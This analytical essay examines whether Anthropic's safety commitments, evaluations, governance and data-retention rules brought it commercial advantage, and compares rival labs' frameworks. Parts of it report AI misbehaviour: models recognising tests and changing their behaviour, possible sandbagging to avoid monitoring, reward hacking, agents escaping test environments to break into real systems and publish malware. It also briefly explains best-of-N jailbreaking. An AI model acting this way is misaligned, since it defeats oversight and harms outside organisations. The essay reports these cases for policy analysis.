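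Anthropic put ASL-3 safeguards into effect for the first time later that month, so two of these changes came shortly before the clauses they altered would have burdened it most. The timing is consistent with a company loosening its promises as they came due, but also with engineers discovering a rule's faults only when they try to apply it. The stated reasons are plausible enough that the timing alone is not enough to decide between these explanations. Together, though, the amendments made the policy depend less on fixed numbers and more on the company's judgement, which made a breach harder for outsiders to identify.

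An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), points out that the company could always revise the policy, but concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". The employee adds that Anthropic had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The 2023 text gave Anthropic less room than this suggests. Its example of an emergency was a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe, a far more extreme case than a commercial rival with looser rules. In a footnote, Anthropic also ruled out using other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for its own, in order to avoid a race to the bottom. It largely abandoned that position when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

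### Why a challenger might make such a promise

The policy placed little burden on Anthropic in 2023. Claude 2 was an ASL-2 model, and many of the safeguards for that level were things the company already did or had promised the White House in July. In its announcement, Anthropic assured customers that the policy would not alter current uses of Claude or disrupt its products. The main burden was on management's time. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Anthropic's chief executive said that he had spent 10–20% of his time on the policy for three months, and that a co-founder had spent half of theirs.

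Anthropic expected the ASL-3 requirements to become "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two, and Amodei said that several teams had to hire much faster to be ready. A promise whose demands mostly come later suits a company with weak models and little money, since it can earn some trust immediately and do most of the required work once it has grown.

A careless company could have made the same promise just as easily, so buyers in 2023 had little reason to treat the policy as proof that Anthropic was more careful than its rivals. They would learn more once keeping the promise required sacrifices. In an interview transcribed in The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that the company's commitments had "held up pretty well", but its models were then still at level 2.

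The first real test was the activation of ASL-3 in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) says that meeting the standard led it to build better filters for requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons, and that it could do so at a reasonable cost. This is some evidence that the company kept its promise when doing so was moderately expensive, but it comes from Anthropic itself, which had already narrowed the security standard. It doesn't show what the company would do if keeping the promise required a long pause while rivals moved ahead.

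The policy also gave outsiders something specific to discuss. Anthropic told customers that the policy resembled the testing of cars and aircraft before sale, although it mostly protected people who were not customers. It gave officials a worked example of how to regulate a technology whose dangers had not yet appeared. According to Amodei, the time he and his co-founder spent on it signaled to employees that the leadership took safety seriously.

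The policy could also have helped a challenger narrow the capability gap without making any technical progress, an advantage Anthropic did not mention. Its thresholds depended on what a model could do, regardless of who built it. If every developer had adopted the same thresholds, the leader would have reached them first and, unless its safeguards were ready, would have had to stop first. The gap would have widened, however, if only the challenger had adopted them.

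### The race to the top

Anthropic said from the beginning that it wanted rivals to copy the policy. It wrote in the announcement that adoption by other leading developers might create a race to the top in which "competitive incentives are directly channeled into solving safety problems". The reasoning was that a company unable to train its next model until it had solved a safety problem would put its best people on that problem. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, stressed that the company was adopting the policy unilaterally and would like all frontier developers to follow.

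At the UK's AI Safety Summit on 1 November 2023, Amodei called responsible scaling policies a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. He said companies would improve on one another's policies and governments would turn the best parts into rules with testing and auditing. In a later interview, he said a company that did well on safety while staying competitive would exert a "gravitational pull" on its rivals through regulation, the kinds of people who want to work at different companies, and sometimes customers' views.

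A safety practice can spread in two ways. A rival may copy it because it is losing contracts, staff or political favour to the company that already has it. This is a race in the sense of the buyer-choice model, where a leader matches the challenger's precautions to win buyers back. Alternatively, the first company may show that the practice is workable, and governments or rivals then adopt it for their own reasons. This is not a race in that sense, and it can happen even if nobody ever chose a supplier because of its safety practices.

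### Whether rivals copied the policy

Three large competitors published comparable frameworks over the next year and a half.

| Developer and framework | Published | Months after Anthropic's | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (Beta) | 18 December 2023 | 3 | UK summit the month before; OpenAI's leadership crisis |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | 8 | Seoul summit the same month |
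| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | 17 | Paris summit the same month |

Anthropic counts it as a success that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months" of its own, though that timing fits OpenAI better than Google DeepMind. The commentator Zvi criticizes the 2026 rewrite in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but also credits Anthropic with getting both companies to write frameworks. In *Clear-Eyed AI* (2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, notes that Meta took 17 months to follow and concludes that if this is a race to the top, it is a slow one. He thinks competition can push developers to be safer but cannot ensure that all of them are safe, so he also wants minimum standards for everyone.

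The frameworks resemble one another in that each ties dangerous abilities to safeguards that must be in place before development or release continues. But Dubach objects that companies under similar regulatory pressure might have written similar documents without Anthropic, which makes the claim of a race to the top difficult to disprove.

The dates give this objection considerable support. In July 2023 Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Before its November summit, the UK government asked leading developers to describe their policies in nine areas, as its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) explains. The first area was "responsible capability scaling". Six companies answered, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, according to the government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

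OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* introduced a team to track catastrophic risks and promised a "Risk-Informed Development Policy" covering tests, protective measures and oversight. OpenAI's statement for the summit (OpenAI, 2023) presents this work as progress on the White House commitments of July. It is dated 26 October, five weeks after Anthropic published its policy. The finished document, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), also refers to those commitments and credits others for publishing responsible scaling policies. OpenAI therefore knew of the earlier policies and was also responding to governments.

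A third influence on OpenAI was its board's dismissal of the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned within days. VentureBeat's *OpenAI announces Preparedness Framework to track and mitigate AI risks* links the framework to the criticism that followed. The crisis may have affected when and how OpenAI presented the framework, but it cannot explain why OpenAI began work on it, since the plan was public three weeks before the dismissal.

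Government pressure explains Meta's timing better than Anthropic's example does. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Meta and other developers promised to publish frameworks for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its framework days before the Paris summit opened. OpenAI treated the summits as deadlines too. In an update for Paris, OpenAI (2025) listed its Preparedness Framework as part of its progress on the promises it made at the two earlier summits.

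Still, the two explanations overlap. The British government's "responsible capability scaling" is close in name and substance to the idea ARC Evals had devised and Anthropic had just adopted, and officials could more easily ask every company for such a policy once one company had shown what it looked like. California, New York and the European Union later required leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and Anthropic says the principles behind the voluntary policies informed such rules. The evidence fits the second mechanism fairly well. Anthropic supplied an early example, and governments applied much of the pressure. There is little sign of the first mechanism, as none of these accounts identifies a customer that OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta lost, or feared losing, for lack of a framework.

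Copying Anthropic's policy did not guarantee lasting caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covers a report by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, which found that the largest developers had since weakened key commitments. In the institute's latest safety ranking, Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C.

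Those grades also illustrate how copying erodes a challenger's advantage. When every serious competitor has a framework, a bank choosing a supplier learns nothing from Anthropic having one. Anthropic might still benefit if outsiders trusted it more for having gone first, or if new laws required things it already did and its rivals had to pay to introduce. But a company interested only in its own sales would not have urged its competitors to copy its main selling point. Anthropic did urge them to, which suggests that it either cared about the wider effect, as it said, or expected to gain from rules that bound everyone.

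### Claude 3 and the promise not to push the frontier

A separate dispute concerns a promise that Anthropic never put in the policy. Several people who dealt with the company in its early years believed that it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, reportedly understood this to be a commitment. The writer Gwern recalled getting a similar impression from a conversation with Amodei in October 2022, that Anthropic would build frontier models for its own safety research but release only second-best ones, waiting for someone else to go first.

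In March 2023, Anthropic said publicly that it had trained the first version of Claude a year earlier and had chosen to use it for safety research before releasing it. It said it was now making Claude available because the gap between Claude and the best public models had become smaller. Anthropic was describing a past decision and made no promise about future ones, but a reader could easily have taken the explanation for a policy.

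In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and said that Opus, the largest of its three models, outperformed competitors, including GPT-4, on most of the standard tests. Critics accused the company of breaking a promise to stay behind the frontier. Some employees reportedly replied that this had never been an explicit commitment and had at most described the company's priorities for a time.

The public evidence consists mainly of people's recollections of private conversations, so it cannot establish what Amodei promised. But those recollections agree with one another, and it matters that an investor could believe Anthropic had made a commitment when the company did not think it had. The written policy does not support the critics, because it allowed Anthropic to release a model of any strength if the right safeguards were in place, and Anthropic classed Claude 3 as ASL-2.

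Whatever Amodei said, a company gives up less by holding back from the frontier when it is behind than when it could lead. Anthropic's statement of March 2023 implies that it gave up a possible lead in 2022 by keeping the first Claude for research. By mid-2023 it was behind OpenAI and had little to lose by holding back. Claude 3 gave it another chance to take the lead, and this time it released the model. Customers got a better model and had no reason to complain. Investors and recruits who had backed Anthropic because they thought it would stay out of the race did have a grievance, but they had no document to hold the company to.

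## Whether outsiders can tell a safer developer from one that only says so

Most of the work that makes an AI model safe happens inside the company that builds it, where customers, officials and job applicants can't see it. This puts careful developers at a disadvantage. Suppose buyers would pay 10 for a careful developer's model and 4 for a careless developer's, and that being careful costs 2. If buyers can tell the two apart, the careful developer keeps 8 and the careless one 4. If they can't, and half of all developers are careful, they will pay about 7 for either model, leaving the careful developer with 5 and the careless one with 7. As careful developers cut their safety work, buyers lower their offers, until every model sells for 4.

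A careful developer can avoid this by giving buyers evidence that careless rivals cannot easily copy. With these numbers, the evidence is worth producing if it costs the careful developer less than 4, because the developer could instead drop its safety work and earn 4. A careless rival will fake the evidence if doing so costs less than 6, the difference between the two prices. Useful evidence therefore costs much less for a company that has done the safety work than for one that hasn't.

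### System cards and risk reports

When a large developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the tests its staff ran and the results. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which assess the dangers of its models more broadly. Companies still do much of the testing behind these documents in-house, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

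In a paper of 13 November 2026, Anthropic itself described how fragile evaluation results can be, writing that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it". Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* lists some of the problems it raised. Scores can change with the order of the answers in a multiple-choice question. A model that refuses every question about suicide gets a perfect refusal score but fails a user in crisis. A model may handle a user's first message well but respond badly by the fifth, which a single-question test would miss.

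A careless developer can appear safe without lying. It can choose easy tests, ask each harmful question only once and make little effort to bring out a model's dangerous abilities. Its system card may be as long as a careful developer's and report better scores. After the model is released, researchers can repeat some of the tests and expose false claims, but they generally cannot test a version without safeguards or see how the company's own staff used the model before release.

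A share prospectus is riskier to falsify, because American law lets investors sue over misleading statements in it. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that nearly a third of the 335 pages Anthropic filed in October 2026 concern risks. One is that new models may arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them. But the law also gives every company a reason to list any danger it can think of, to keep investors from complaining later, so a careless developer's lawyers would recommend much the same list.

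### Models that recognize a test

Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that its models' possible awareness of its tests creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, which draws on a draft that Reuters had reviewed. This limitation affects nearly all the other evidence, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use.

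Anthropic had studied this effect a year earlier in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the model said it was being tested or refused to answer about 13% of the time. When researchers suppressed the internal activity they associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so test awareness explained only part of its apparent improvement.

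The problem has since grown. Anthropic used tools that read the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, to look for signs that the model took a situation for a test and changed a real choice as a result. This happened in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, readers cannot tell how far to discount the good results.

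A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Anthropic's 2026 risk report considers this possibility, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The model might be trying to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces. A developer could then honestly report finding no danger in a model that is dangerous.

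Test awareness therefore makes safety hard to observe even for the developer. It also gives companies a reason not to look for it, because only a company that looks can report a figure like 43%. A company that never looked would publish a system card without such a figure, and a buyer comparing the two cards might prefer that one.

### Outside tests and ratings

Independent testers have less reason than a developer to choose flattering tests. Two outside organizations, the UK government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, tested Sonnet 4.5 and also noticed that it could often recognize when it was being tested. In the United States, developers can voluntarily submit models to a federal testing centre.

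Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control of AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results from these tests may reveal little beyond the specific settings testers tried. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, added that results become less reliable as testers move from single models to groups of AI agents. NPR also describes the relationship between testers and developers as lopsided, with no common rules for testers and possible conflicts of interest. A tester that needs a developer's permission or money has a reason to keep it happy. A careless company could therefore appear careful by inviting a friendly tester, or by giving a strict one little time.

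Testers need less cooperation from a developer when its model is already available. In December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker covering 17 benchmarks, including one for "reward hacking", in which a model gets a good score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, two Anthropic models 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. The test used only 25 scenarios, so the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is much weaker evidence than the gap between either of them and xAI or Google.

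Google did much better on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against its Gemini 4 Argon, the best result, and 94.3% of the time against the weakest model, from Nvidia. Anthropic's models were close behind Google's. For a buyer worried about hijacked agents, these figures are more useful than a developer's general reputation, and they do not always favour the company best known for safety. But developers can train their models to do well on a benchmark once they know what it contains. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings, though it also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it rates.

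Ratings of whole companies are broader. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected public documents, test results and news reports up to 3 June 2026, and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the area grades.

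| Developer | Overall score | Overall grade | Current harms | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | F | D+ |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | F | D |

Anthropic led the index in five of the six areas, and OpenAI led in risk assessment. Anthropic earned its highest grade for sharing information, which accounts for 10 of the 37 indicators, including whether a company answered the institute's own survey. On existential safety, meaning preparation for extreme risks from future systems, Anthropic did no better than OpenAI. The index is therefore better evidence of Anthropic's lead in openness than of any lead in preventing a catastrophe.

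A careless company could raise its grade by publishing more documents, signing more voluntary codes and answering the survey, but it would find it harder to improve its results on outside benchmarks or its record of incidents. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. It also cannot judge how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns prospective buyers that the scores do not certify how safely a model will perform in use. The evidence stops in early June, so the grades do not reflect the incidents that companies disclosed that summer.

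### Governance and spending

Anthropic also offers its governance structure as evidence. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Ordinary shareholders therefore cannot force the company to put profit first.

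The trust has less power than this suggests. It can dismiss the chief executive only through the directors it elects, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi writes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and he considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The two members of the board's safety and risk committee are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports. Anthropic has also used an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors.

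Founders who didn't care about safety would also want 50.1% of the votes, so that part of the structure is weak evidence of their motives. The trust is better evidence because it takes some power away from them. But a careless company could set up a similar trust and appoint agreeable trustees. Outsiders could tell the two trusts apart only when the trustees needed to block something profitable.

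Spending should be harder to fake, since a company cannot use the same chips for safety research and for building its next model at the same time. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work during a sample week in July. Business Today's *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’* reports this as 6% of the company's computing power, which would be a larger amount because Anthropic also uses computers to serve customers.

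Even the correct version of the figure covers only one week, and Anthropic decided what counted as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions reliably could count as safety or as product development, so a careless company could report a higher share by changing its labels. The percentage also doesn't show how much computing power goes to safety. A company that devotes 3% of 300 units to safety uses 9 units, while one that devotes 6% of 100 uses 6. The figure would help buyers more if every developer reported it under the same definitions and an outsider checked the records. The draft prospectus called safety work "resource-intensive" but gave no figure for what Anthropic spends on it.

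### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI said that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. While looking for answers to a test, the agents had exploited unknown software flaws to escape from a test environment. Other companies then searched their own records. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three in which its models had reached real organizations' systems. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic case in September. Google and Meta also disclosed cases.

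Anthropic blamed a mistake by an outside testing company, which had left the models connected to the internet although the models had been told they were offline. In one case, an early model found a password, gained administrator access, changed system settings and viewed someone's personal information, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. In another, a model published a malicious software package that real computers downloaded and ran. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had tried to evade oversight or pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

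The testing company, Irregular, also worked for OpenAI. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model attacked a real website whose address matched that of a fictional target. Irregular later found that the same fault in one test scenario had caused the cases its customers disclosed. These cases are therefore weak evidence of which developer was more careful, although both developers could have checked the test environment. The Hugging Face attack is stronger evidence about OpenAI, because OpenAI's agents broke out of the company's own test environment.

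There is a good argument that Anthropic's disclosure is a sign of honesty, but self-interest could also explain it. Two of the affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusion, so it might have been able to stay silent, and a company that cared only about its image would have been tempted to. But Anthropic looked for incidents only after OpenAI's case was public, when customers and officials were likely to ask every developer about similar ones. By then, admitting to three smaller incidents was less damaging than it would have been a month earlier. Anthropic also shared a testing company with OpenAI, so the fault might have come out anyway.

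Outsiders also cannot judge a developer's safety by counting its disclosures. A company that has 10 incidents and reports nine looks worse than one that has 40 and reports four. Who disclosed an incident is more informative than how many were disclosed. Reuters counted more than 15 incidents involving OpenAI that came to light within two months, some through outside researchers and Australia's prime minister. When outsiders reveal a case first, they raise doubts about whether the company would have found or reported it. Anthropic's reputation benefits from having found its first three cases itself, but a developer that never searched its records would have had none to report.

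Anthropic told investors that it expects the market to reward trustworthy AI, but conceded that the returns on its safety work are unclear. Sales during the months of the incidents are inconclusive. Zvi reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the second. That was slow growth by its standards, and he thinks it struggled relative to OpenAI. He mainly blames the quality of its models, and also mentions customers' problems with data retention and possible seasonal effects. His account suggests that buyers were responding to model quality. If they had been punishing careless developers, OpenAI should have suffered most, because it had the most serious incident and the most cases.

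This is weak evidence against a reward for trust. Companies take months to change suppliers, and some of Anthropic's customers may have stayed because it was open about its cases. Quarterly revenue cannot separate these effects from the effect of a rival's new model. Investors did react visibly in September, but to Dario Amodei's call for slower AI development. The Nasdaq 100 lost more than $600 billion in two days because traders feared that companies would buy fewer chips.

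### Evaluators inside the company and compulsory audits

In the same essay, published on 12 September, Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit "embedded evaluators", outside testers with continuing access to a developer's work. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. At the end of the month, both companies and four others signed a White House accord that included a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

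Embedded evaluators could fill many of the gaps in the evidence above. They could see whether staff had tried hard to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, whether the company had left bad results out of a system card, and what it counted as safety research. Anthropic kept most of this information private under the 2023 policy. This evidence is also hard to fake, because a careless company risks more than a careful company does by letting evaluators in.

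The evaluators would not need to catch everything. In the earlier example of a developer tempted to cheat in a market that is likely to last, the developer does better by being honest once the chance of customers finding out exceeds about 22%. But the evaluators raise this chance only if they can tell the public, and not just management, what they find.

Much therefore depends on the terms evaluators work under, and OpenAI's first arrangement left room for doubt. Zvi called its evaluators "somewhat embedded" in mid-November (*AI #195*) and wrote in early December that OpenAI was allowing "at least some form" of them (*AI #197*). A careless developer could limit evaluators to selected projects, require its approval before they publish, or replace those who find too much. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes the general point in its title.

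Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the federal testing centre, objects that the companies are drawing up their own auditing standards instead of asking for more government oversight. He now chairs an industry group for AI evaluators, so he has an interest in how this market develops. But his objection is sound, because a buyer cannot compare two developers if each has chosen its own evaluator and standard.

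Illinois will require audits from 2028. Undergoing a compulsory audit does not show that a company was willing to be audited, since careless developers must undergo one too. The results could still distinguish between companies, but only if auditors published detailed findings and used a common standard. A simple pass would make every compliant developer look alike. If auditors checked each company only against its own safety policy, a company that had promised little would pass more easily than one that had promised a lot.

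A developer that can replace a strict auditor with a lenient one has some control over its own results. A regulator could remove that control by assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund. The first compulsory audit will also come too late to inform many buyers' choices of supplier, since the developers in the Future of Life Institute's index released several generations of models in 2026 alone.

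Auditors can confirm that a company kept customers' data private, ran the tests it promised and reported its incidents. Business customers already want to know most of this, so audits could help a careful challenger sell product safety. Even strict auditors would have much more trouble confirming that a model will not help cause a catastrophe, because they rely on the same tests as the developer, and the model may recognize that it is being tested.

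## What business customers reward and what they refuse

According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Dario Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic has succeeded commercially because it aims to build safe AI, and businesses want models they can easily control and understand. He argued that avoiding disaster requires the same qualities. If he is right, a company that works to prevent catastrophes also makes its products safer, and its customers help pay for both.

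Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus mentions the "Company Purpose", developing advanced AI for the benefit of humanity, 42 times by the count in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Anthropic told investors to expect a reward for trustworthy AI, but it attributed Claude's spread through businesses to users who recommend it. People who experience Claude's value "become advocates within their organizations", Anthropic wrote in a passage quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026), and their teams and employers then follow. An employee who recommends Claude to a manager has usually judged how well it works, not how Anthropic tests it for dangerous abilities. Anthropic also acknowledged that it needs increasingly capable models to attract customers and that stronger safeguards can delay those models, as The Indian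 Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports.

### What the sales figures show

Anthropic's revenue grew from about $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025. In the first half of 2026 it was $16.3 billion, about 14 times the total for the first half of 2025. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated in June that business customers supplied 80% of revenue. Many of them use Claude through its API, which lets other companies build the model into their own products. In Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), Amodei said that most of Anthropic's revenue came through the API.

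The number of large customers grew almost as fast. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, compared with just over 950 in the year before, and more than 1,900 brought in at least $1 million. Anthropic also came to depend less on its biggest accounts. Two customers supplied a quarter of its revenue in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, the five largest together supplied a quarter, and none supplied more than 10%, according to The Irish Times. The top five's share fell from 36% in the first quarter to 21% in the third, although each spent more than ever. The preferences of two companies could have explained much of Anthropic's success in 2025, but an explanation of the later growth has to fit thousands of buyers.

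Most of that growth seems to have come from companies that were already customers. PitchBook had assumed that a group of customers who spent $100 one year would spend $140 to $170 the next, but the figure in the prospectus was about $900. A reputation for safety should matter most when a company first chooses a supplier, since that is when its lawyers and security staff examine the terms. A ninefold increase after that point more likely means that employees found more work for Claude.

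About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who paid by usage, and heavy usage is not always deliberate. An AI consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026).

### Trust or coding ability

InterCapital, an investment firm, gives three reasons for Claude's appeal to businesses. One is coding, where it puts Claude's share of business work at 42% to 54%, compared with roughly 21% for OpenAI. Another is Claude's performance in reasoning and with long documents. The third is reliability for regulated industries, which is largely about trust. InterCapital says that Anthropic's legal status as a public benefit corporation, its Long-Term Benefit Trust and its published safety research have made the company the default choice in finance, law,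 defence and healthcare, where buyers examine a supplier's governance before signing. It gives no figures to support this claim.

InterCapital describes the coding figures as independent survey data, but they match survey results from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm and Anthropic investor that gains if buyers think Claude is winning.

Menlo has also published some of the better survey evidence for the trust explanation. For *2024: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, it surveyed 600 IT decision-makers at American companies. Their most common reasons for moving to a new model were security and safety (46%), price (44%), performance (42%) and expanded capabilities (41%). With 600 respondents, each figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the order could easily have been different. "Security and safety" is also a broad answer, and a bank's IT manager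 who chose it was probably thinking of leaked data rather than biological weapons. In 2025 Menlo reported that customers were moving to the best-performing models even when older ones had become much cheaper.

The timing of Anthropic's growth also suggests that coding drove it more than trust did. The company was known for safety from its founding in 2021 and published its responsible scaling policy in 2023, but its 2024 revenue was less than a tenth of its 2025 revenue. Claude Code, its tool for writing and editing software with little supervision, came out in early 2025. Between March and July of that year, the company's annualized revenue rose from $1.4 billion to nearly $4.5 billion. Trust may have contributed, since a reputation can take years to attract customers, but it does not explain why sales rose sharply when they did.

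In February 2026 Anthropic weakened the central promise of its safety policy. Two months later it passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time, according to data from Ramp, a company that issues corporate cards. If many businesses had been buying Claude because of that promise, Anthropic should have lost some of them when it weakened the promise. But two months is a short time to change suppliers, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in the same period may have won it sympathy. The figures therefore make it less likely that the change had a large effect on business customers, but they don't rule out some effect.

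Another possibility is that Anthropic paid more attention to businesses. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes Anthropic's lead largely to an early focus on enterprise customers, when OpenAI was better known for a consumer product. A company that focuses on what businesses ask for will tend to offer both good coding tools and good privacy terms, so the two would go together even if only one of them drove sales.

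Trust and coding ability may also matter at different stages of a purchase. A bank's programmers may want the model that writes the best software, while its security department can forbid any model that fails its rules. A supplier would then need a good enough safety record to sell to banks and hospitals, but exceeding their requirements wouldn't help it beat a rival that also met them. In the buyer-choice model described earlier, by contrast, every extra unit of safety could make up for some missing capability.

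The growth of 2025 and 2026 is also weak evidence about trailing developers. Many businesses that chose Claude for coding thought it was the best product for the job, so they were not accepting a weaker product from a more trustworthy company. A developer that trails on general capability can still lead on the task customers pay most for.

A choice experiment could separate these causes. Researchers would show buyers pairs of offers that differed in price, accuracy, data terms and safety testing, and estimate from their choices what each feature was worth to them. If buyers chose a $10 model with outside tests for catastrophic risks as often as an otherwise identical $9 model without them, the tests would be worth about $1 to them. Anthropic's sales figures can't provide such an estimate, because its models, prices and reputation all changed at once. But in June 2026 the company gave some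 customers a similar real choice, between a stronger model that came with the company keeping their data and an older one that did not.

### The 30-day rule

Under zero data retention, an AI provider does not store a customer's prompts or the model's answers. Banks, law firms and hospitals like this because the provider then holds nothing that it could leak or its staff could read. In May 2026 Anthropic was advertising control over data as a form of responsible AI. It told large companies that they could set how long it kept their data and that, by default, it would not train models on their prompts.

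On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable has additional safeguards and is on general sale, while Mythos is available only to approved partners. Anthropic required that all prompts and answers for both be kept for 30 days, including those of customers who had zero data retention on its other models.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. If a filter stops 99% of them, an attacker who sends 300 still has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through. A system that checks each prompt separately and then deletes it cannot connect a successful prompt with the others. Spying and extortion campaigns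 are similarly hard to detect because each step can look like ordinary work.

By default, no Anthropic staff could read a customer's stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation in certain cases, such as when an automated system had flagged it, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless a system had flagged it or the law required the company to keep it.

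The rule affected fairly few customers, because Anthropic already kept conversations on its consumer plans and businesses could still use its other models with zero retention. But they included the kinds of regulated companies that are supposed to value a careful supplier most.

### Why customers objected

Some customers supported Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule. Anthropic's June text, copied in Hacker News' *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, includes endorsements from the security chiefs of Databricks and Stripe. Stripe's security chief said Anthropic was "setting a strong standard" by being open about how it handled data. However, companies choose which endorsements to print, and other customers reacted badly. The day after Fable 5 was released, Microsoft, which resells it, told its employees not to use it for work, according to Mentat's *Zero, with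 an asterisk* (2026).

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) explains that many regulated companies understood the security argument but still could not use the models. If Anthropic stored their data, they had to notify their own customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules on sensitive material. Many also have to control who sees privileged legal documents, inside information or reports on drug safety. They did not object to review itself, but Anthropic's reviewers lacked the training and clearance that the companies' own staff had to read such material.

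Anthropic and its customers were both asking for something they called safety. Anthropic wanted to catch attackers, whose victims could be anyone. Its customers wanted to protect their clients' secrets and follow their industries' rules, and a breach of confidentiality would have harmed them directly.

Companies that stayed with an older Claude model gave up capability to keep their data terms. This suggests that some buyers will accept a weaker model in return for product safety, which supports part of the argument for trailing developers. It also fits the idea of a pass mark, since a bank whose rules forbid outside storage cannot use the stronger model however good it is. But the storage these buyers refused was meant to prevent misuse, and Anthropic was the company best known for preventing it. Its general reputation for safety did not persuade them to let it hold their data.

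### OpenAI keeps zero retention

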